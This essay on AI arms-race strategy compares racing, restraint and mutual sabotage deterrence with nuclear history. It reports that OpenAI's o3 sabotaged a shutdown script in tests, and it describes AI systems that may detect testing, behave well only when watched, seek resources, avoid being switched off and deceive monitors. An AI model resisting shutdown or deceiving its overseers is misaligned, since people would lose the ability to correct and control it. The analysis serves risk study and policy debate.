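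Rendall and colleagues base their argument about loss of control on how developers train AI. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, but many different aims could lead to the same behaviour, so a developer may not learn which aim the system has until circumstances change. Models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Whatever a system's aims are, it will usually have a better chance of achieving them if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has not solved this problem. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for such research, draw money and people away from it, and make the rivals too secretive to work on it together.

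The likelihood of this outcome is disputed. The authors cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. These were opinions about systems that did not yet exist, so they are evidence of how worried the researchers were, not of how large the risk is. The authors' main reply to sceptics is that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They also fear that early success will lead to complacency. They believe this has happened with nuclear weapons, with governments treating decades without a nuclear war as a sign that deterrence will always work.

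### Why racing might not pay

A government could accept all of this and still race because it believes losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a bad choice even for a government that cares only about its own interests. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive nearly every decision about AI. They begin with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then change two of them. The table shows one country's payoffs.

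| | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a supporter of racing sees it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks of a race included | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had.

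The authors assign a lower payoff to the outcome in which both sides race because they count several separate routes to catastrophe. They list misaligned AI taking power, misuse by whoever controls an obedient AGI, preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the danger from misaligned AI. The other dangers would require laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a race would not leave enough time for them.

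Some proponents of restraint assign a lower payoff to racing alone because they doubt that arriving first would bring dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. An extremely rapid advance might produce a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

With these changes, racing no longer beats restraint in every case, but it is never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival will race.

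The case for restraint therefore depends on another of the authors' claims, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if the country races and with probability *q* if it holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*p* and holding back 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. The authors warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the exact figure of two-thirds is not meaningful. The calculation does show that restraint has to change the rival's behaviour substantially, which is why the authors put so much weight on agreements and deterrence.

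They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They also acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, in which case holding back could be better even if the rival were racing.

### Weapons do not pursue aims

Loss of control over an AI system, the most serious of the three risks, has no precedent in the nuclear record. Warheads have no aims and cannot hide faults from inspectors or copy themselves, and every close call between 1961 and 1995 came from equipment, procedures or human judgement. The number of nuclear incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI system is to escape control. The comparison is weaker evidence on this point, and anyone who fears loss of control has to base the argument on the behaviour of AI systems themselves.

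The difference also makes the AI case worse, because many nuclear safeguards worked only against faults that did not adapt. Officers caught the false alarm of June 1980 partly because their screens disagreed, and a warhead's stronglink opens only to a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning is very unlikely to produce. A capable AI system with aims of its own might show the same false information on every screen, or behave well while it was being observed. After an accidental detonation, people would still control the rest of the arsenal, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone could regain control of a superintelligence determined to prevent it.

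AI developers have an advantage over nuclear planners. Nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, but a company can run thousands of tests on a model, study its failures and retrain it. Developers could learn from trial and error if dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker systems, though experts disagree about whether it would. Developers would also have to act on what they found, and Sagan's account of blame and unreported incidents gives little reason to assume that they would.

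The risk of losing control also changes what rivals have to gain from an agreement. In the nuclear race, a state that pulled ahead still controlled its own weapons. If the winner of an AI race could lose control of its system, both sides would have a reason to hold back that Washington and Moscow never had. That reason matters only to leaders who believe the danger is real. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

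### The high-reliability reply

A supporter of high-reliability theory would object that a technology's danger is not enough to justify restraint. Air traffic controllers handle dangerous technology every day, and the nuclear forces became safer as engineers put better switches into warheads and NORAD changed its messages. On this view, AI companies should become more careful, and how fast they work is secondary. *High reliability organizations* sets out advice from the management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe on how to do this: notice weak signals of trouble, resist simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from failure, and defer to people with expertise.

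It is doubtful that AI companies could meet this standard. Dulac and colleagues point out that the organisations in the original studies had stable technology, which La Porte and Consolini themselves said the staff understood almost completely. Safety was also their main purpose, or close to it. In peacetime, for example, an aircraft carrier loses little by cancelling flights in bad weather.

They contrast these organisations with NASA's Space Shuttle programme, which worked with new technology under pressure to launch. More than 3,000 waivers allowed the Shuttle to fly with unresolved problems in its most critical components. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, managers gave staff a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the International Space Station. An AI company is closer to the Shuttle programme than to air traffic control if it doesn't fully understand its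 models and is trying to beat a competitor's release.

That does not make accidents inevitable. Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated backups as almost the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or build in slack. Air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Sagan recommended a similar approach for nuclear weapons, with very small arsenals and warheads stored away from their missiles.

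In AI, slack would mean being able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems are no more capable than its safety methods can handle. The developer can use tests to learn when its systems are about to exceed that limit, but the tests are of little use if it cannot stop. A careful company therefore also needs some restraint, though much less than the halt that Perrow's reasoning would imply.

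It may not be able to keep that slack on its own. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem that Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, so an agreement might need only a handful of members at first. Rendall and colleagues also see some hope. A country that finds a reliable way to align AI has good reason to give the method to its rivals, as the United States did with permissive action links, because no country gains when another loses control.

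## The view that the nuclear age argues for staying ahead

Advocates of an American lead in AI accept much of the history behind the case for restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that surviving the Cold War took "too much luck". In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he concludes that democracies must reach superintelligence well before authoritarian governments do, because only a country with time to spare can be careful.

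### A lead that can be spent

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of a billion scientists and to complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

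He thinks such an advantage could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The loser of the race would then have no second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this would work, because a defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test the plan before risking its own cities.

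Aschenbrenner thinks the size of the lead matters a great deal. If the United States were only two months ahead, he expects it would rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are building their own successors, for fear that China was about to catch up. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months to check that its systems were under control. It could also shift much of its compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, from making AI more capable to making it safe. He calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead.

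The lead would also give the United States bargaining power. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Aschenbrenner thinks any earlier treaty would be unstable. He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s held because each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could overturn the balance with a secret programme. With superintelligence, a country that cheated and gained a few months might gain a decisive advantage.

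### Winning as national policy

In November 2024 a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, turned this kind of thinking into a proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members approved the report. The commission proposed two measures, neither of which concerned safety. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give the project a "DX" rating so that it had national priority for supplies.

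*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) estimates that the original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as *Please Don't Win the AI Race* points out. A government programme would therefore matter more for the priority and secrecy it could impose than for its money.

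The Trump administration talks about winning in broader terms. The president has said that America started the AI race and "is going to win it", and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Much of this language is about industry and markets, and a government can want to lead in those without trying to build superintelligence first.

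A harder version of the argument comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute that works on nuclear strategy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject a deal with China at any stage. They argue that the law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies evaded it. They cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms agreements. They also think inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same AI model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They advise denying China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services, and going "as quickly as possible".

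Versailles is weak support for the claim that cheating would go unseen. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to act. The article also reports tests from May 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The authors write that such systems are developing "a mind of their own". Yet they propose no point at which the United States would slow down to deal with the problem, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for that purpose. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that describes these tests.)

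### The danger of a long wait

The political scientist Sarah Kreps wants speed for a different reason. She thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far a rival has got or what it intends. The security dilemma then leads each to assume the worst. Her evidence is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty and leave fewer chances to misjudge.

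Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals who saw similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. This would work only if rivals could follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and computing use. She acknowledges that a state that opened up while its rival hid its progress could be at a disadvantage.

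Nuclear history supports Kreps's case for openness better than her case for speed. The United States built the bomb as fast as it could and the Soviet Union followed within four years, but the worst crisis came thirteen years after that. Fast development had not removed the uncertainty. Reconnaissance satellites, the hotline and arms talks later reduced it by letting each side observe the other or talk to it. A race to artificial general intelligence would give both sides more reason to hide their work.

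Her argument also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the wait is already too short to be shortened by much.

### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States once held the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner describes. From August 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, write that the bomb gave it unparalleled international influence. That influence did not stop the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The early arsenal was also small. Ord notes that at the end of the war American plants were producing enough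 uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, although plutonium bombs were cheaper and easier to produce in number.

The American nuclear monopoly did not produce an agreement either. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Aschenbrenner's precedent for bargaining from strength is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think this shared vulnerability made the treaty possible. If so, the precedent counts against waiting to negotiate until one side has won the race.

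The American lead soon shrank. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. President Kennedy put the odds of disaster during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. An advocate of staying ahead can reply that an atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one, whereas an AI system that speeds up research could widen its owner's lead. That difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast about AI rather than on what happened after 1945.

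American leaders also had chances to use their lead to proceed more cautiously. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr, hoping to avoid an arms race, urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Ord recounts that Bohr persuaded President Roosevelt but that Winston Churchill refused. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the American research effort, had already told the atomic scientists to leave policy alone and make the bomb. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. A country that has spent heavily to gain a lead may find it hard to slow down, even after the rival it feared is gone.

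### How fast the secrets leaked

Soviet spies had begun to erode the lead before the United States had a bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the British research, at about the time American scientists saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord reports estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

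Some of the secrecy gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. The US government released an official account of the project three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

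Ord thinks AI researchers must work on safety while they build more powerful systems, rather than leave it until just before they reach general intelligence, as some people have suggested. He expects that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to spies within two months to two years of each breakthrough. Rivals would then be so close behind that almost no time would be left for safety. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied this well, with help from recruits who believed in communism, but he still guesses that spying will remain effective.

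The ideas behind the bomb leaked well before the American monopoly ended, because even with the designs in hand, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies a finished AI model has the product itself, not just the plans, but still needs compute to run it at scale. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could wipe out the American lead and wants the government to lock down the laboratories. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected.

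### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race would defeat its own purpose even if a government could protect its lead. They grant the racers two assumptions, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know this and put their survival first, and examine what else would follow.

The first consequence is a risk of war. If China believed that an American project would soon neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack the data centres while it still could, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Three things could prevent an attack, but each undermines the case for racing. China might not understand what was at stake, in which case it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, though its huge data centres and heavy power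 use would make it hard to hide. China might also think it could win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. Good security does not help, because preventing a rival from keeping up by stealing the technology gives it more reason to attack.

If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control also becomes more likely. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive lead probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Methods for controlling AI would have to keep pace, and a mistake would involve a system stronger than any army. Even a system that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it. They could use it against their own country as well as against China, which is a problem for the argument that racing defends democracy.

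Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if neither races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has an expected value of 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

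That low threshold depends on how bad winning alone would be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half. At 10, restraint would never be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, rated winning alone as no worse than mutual restraint. The trap argument therefore holds only if winning is very dangerous for the winner.

### The best reply for advocates of a lead

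Advocates can avoid much of the trap by claiming only that a lead is useful but not decisive. If so, China has less reason to risk war over it, and AI need not advance so fast that nobody can control it. The leader would still have more room to slow down than a country that was behind. The Cold War gives this reply some support. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union responded to the American programme by spying on it. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

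Katzke and Futerman also give an example that supports staying ahead. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard both outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman would answer that an agreement could lower the 20 per cent. An advocate of staying ahead can accept that and still want a lead in case the talks fail. The essay *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* adds that without the Manhattan Project, several countries would probably have built the bomb at about the same time. A pause in AI could likewise leave more rivals at the same level.

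A lead over China would not by itself let an American company slow down, because its closest competitors are also American. Aschenbrenner's solution is for the government to take over the leading laboratories, which would worsen the concentration of power. Binding rules on all American developers could also turn a national lead into time for safety. The government would need to set these rules early and specify which test results would trigger a pause, because officials in 1945 found it so hard to stop a project that was about to succeed. This version of the argument supports export controls and better security at the laboratories, but not a crash programme to reach AGI first.

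## The view that rivals can deter each other from building superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman treat the risk that China would attack an American superintelligence project as a reason not to start one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the same risk as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain sole control of superintelligence. If every government expected this, none would seek sole control. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

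### How the threat would work

The proposal starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them and might neutralise other countries' nuclear forces, while one that lost control would endanger everyone, including its allies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, focuses on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and it is also the stage at which people would supervise the systems least.

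A threatened state would escalate in steps, beginning with spying and covert sabotage of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy targets for now, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

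To keep the stand-off stable, governments would tell one another which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. They would avoid protecting their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence, and they would gradually supplement spying with inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to serve for some years, until states can move to deterrence they can verify.

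The argument contains both a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurred the two. They test only the forecast, by listing the features that made nuclear deterrence work and checking whether AI shares them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis runs a similar test using seven conditions from deterrence theory. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed in 2023 that states should enforce a halt to frontier AI, by airstrike if necessary.

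### What would trigger an attack

AI research has no single, detectable event that could serve as a trigger for retaliation, as a missile launch does in nuclear deterrence. Abecassis notes that AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers and expects the effect to grow smoothly. A developer could therefore approach full automation of that work in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A state also can't easily forbid only the dangerous skills, because a model that writes better software is probably better at AI research too. Its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be, and they can improve it considerably after training.

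Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without human help would be a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example fits AI only in part, because a government that attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, but a company that automates a little more of its research each month may cross a foreign government's line without its own government noticing.

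Detection is harder still, because a satellite can find a large data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to hide their data centres or spread training over many sites. Abecassis fears that a recursion could finish before a rival recognised it, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would last months to years according to most projections.

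Abecassis also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections the state making the threat cannot tell when to carry it out. Espionage could provide that information while laboratories remain easy to penetrate, but it would work less well against a secret government project, which is what a rival would fear most.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

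Nuclear retaliation is catastrophic even if only a few warheads get through, but sabotage has to stop a project and keep it stopped, which Abecassis doubts it can do. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on the designers' guesses about how hard data centres are to disable.

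Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM on similar grounds soon after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their judgement that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Oscar Delaney, who has since reviewed the debate, sees more ways to cause delay. His *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that Washington might then not trust the model with military work. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years, though few governments would regard that as limited sabotage.

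Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a wrecked project at −10 and holding back at 0, and expects sabotage to succeed nine times in ten. Racing then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so the government would still race. It would hold back if sabotage were slightly more reliable, if the prize were smaller, or if being sabotaged meant losing more than the project itself.

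Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend heavily to protect its project and would have a reason to choose less provocative methods. If it rejected all talks and built defences instead, its rivals would learn what it intended. On this account, MAIM might slow a race even if it could not prevent one.

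### Prevention in place of punishment

Much of the dispute arises because mutual assured destruction threatens to punish an attacker afterwards, whereas MAIM threatens mainly to stop a rival's project from succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject some of the conditions that Wildeford and Delaney took from the nuclear case. They argue that nobody needs forces that can survive a first strike, because sabotage comes before the rival has a superweapon. They also say that a developer who fears sabotage will be cautious even if it could never prove who was responsible.

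The point about surviving forces is sound, but the one about attribution conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's plan. They want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning fails if the rival's engineers mistake the sabotage for a technical fault or cannot tell which country caused it.

Mazarr thinks the emphasis on prevention makes MAIM less stable than its nuclear model. Neither side in the Cold War could gain by striking first, so both could safely wait. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because a rival that reaches superintelligence may be able to block any later attack. Abecassis adds that strategists often consider prevention less likely to escalate than punishment, but that it deters only if it makes the rival project's failure nearly certain. If sabotage merely delays the project, the threatening state has to add wider attacks, which makes MAIM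 a form of punishment.

### Threatening a nuclear-armed rival

Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack on its nuclear programme, but the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney think either country could deter the other from attempting sabotage. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials grasp the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

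A serious problem for MAIM is that the attacks most likely to stop a project are also the most likely to start a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains that no state could bomb American data centres anonymously, and that a campaign large enough to cripple the industry might well lead to war. Cyberattacks, subtle sabotage and the murder of researchers are easier to deny, and some would be too limited for a threat of nuclear retaliation to be believable. But Mueller thinks attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

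A desperate government might accept that risk. Mueller can imagine China's leaders, if they faced decisive defeat in AI, feeling as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they began a disastrous war. But he also thinks they may not want to attack, because China could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

Delaney estimates the likelihood of each step in the chain. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and they are not fully independent, because China is more likely to attack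 if it expects Washington to give way. But they show that MAIM can seem plausible at every step and still probably not happen.

### Making attacks pointless

Some critics want to protect AI projects instead of keeping them vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare society to withstand AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War for ways to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

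The Cold War parallel is imperfect here because a data centre that survives an attack preserves its owner's ability to pull ahead, and not only to retaliate, as a surviving missile submarine does. A rival might therefore want to strike before the protection is finished. Mazarr answers that no country will pull ahead suddenly, because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is wrong, stronger defences could alarm a rival more than they reassure it.

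Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on inside a project and disrupt it without missiles. But the same weakness would help criminals and terrorists steal advanced models, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to prevent.

Abecassis would keep the threat but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a rule would also delay useful AI that poses no danger.

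### Whether AI could undo a second-strike capability

The case for sabotage depends heavily on the belief that superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks this is very unlikely. A state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would depend on thousands of untested steps, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chances of success. A cyberattack might cut the enemy's communications, but only temporarily, and a physical attack would have to follow.

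Fearon also argues that some things are beyond any intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no computer has the information to predict the result. Missile defence has a different limit, because bombs do not have to arrive by missile. Concern about American defences appears to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state could smuggle weapons into its enemy's cities. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders. He thinks people cannot usefully discuss policy if they may imagine any power at all for AI.

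North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. If he is right, a country that grew enormously rich through AI likewise could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Losing the race would then be bearable, and neither a reckless race nor a campaign of sabotage would be worth the danger.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, share many of Fearon's doubts but remain unsure. Nuclear weapons rely on simple, old technology and are not connected to networks, and seawater limits how well anyone can hear a submarine, but an AI might still find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders. They also stress how little nuclear deterrence covers. It did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear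 war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that lost the AI race could therefore keep its own territory but lose much of its influence elsewhere. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory its rival does not consider vital.

His argument is weakest on timing, because his countermeasures work only if the defender deploys them in time. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines that are hard to find. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress between 2030 and 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea. One route might be better superconductors, which can detect the faint magnetic disturbance from a metal hull.

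The scenario is an illustration, and according to the paper, nobody can yet project how far AI will speed up science. Fearon relays one possible remedy, moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. New delivery systems would take longer. Deterrence may fail if detection improves faster than governments can redeploy their weapons, and Fearon's essay does not settle whether that will happen.

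Hurried countermeasures would create new dangers. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might give more officers authority to launch, in case drones killed the president, or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Both measures would make retaliation more certain but weaken protection against accidental or unauthorized launches, the "never" half of the always/never dilemma. Fear of AI could thus make a nuclear accident more likely even if no AI became able to disarm a nuclear power.

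Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if a sudden jump would give its rival a decisive advantage, it may see attacking as less dangerous than waiting. They warn that uncertainty about which situation applies may have produced a period of "false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations.

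### False alarms in a sabotage regime

A government that feared such a jump would have to decide whether to attack on uncertain evidence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that agreed lines and inspections would reduce the danger. Their answer is fair where governments would have attacked anyway, but a government that had publicly promised to stop a recursion would feel pressure to act on a report it might otherwise have waited to confirm.

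False alarms about AI would be harder to check than most of those in the Cold War. During the NORAD alarms, officers could consult working sensors to see whether missiles were in the air. A surge in a data centre's power use could come from recursive self-improvement or from a popular new product. A stolen document might describe what a company hoped to achieve rather than what it had done. Able Archer is a closer precedent, because the NATO activity was real and only its purpose was in doubt.

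Sabotage could also cause undue alarm in the targeted country. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected covert attacks might blame a rival for a software fault or a power cut. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so a limited attack might look more serious than the attacker intended.

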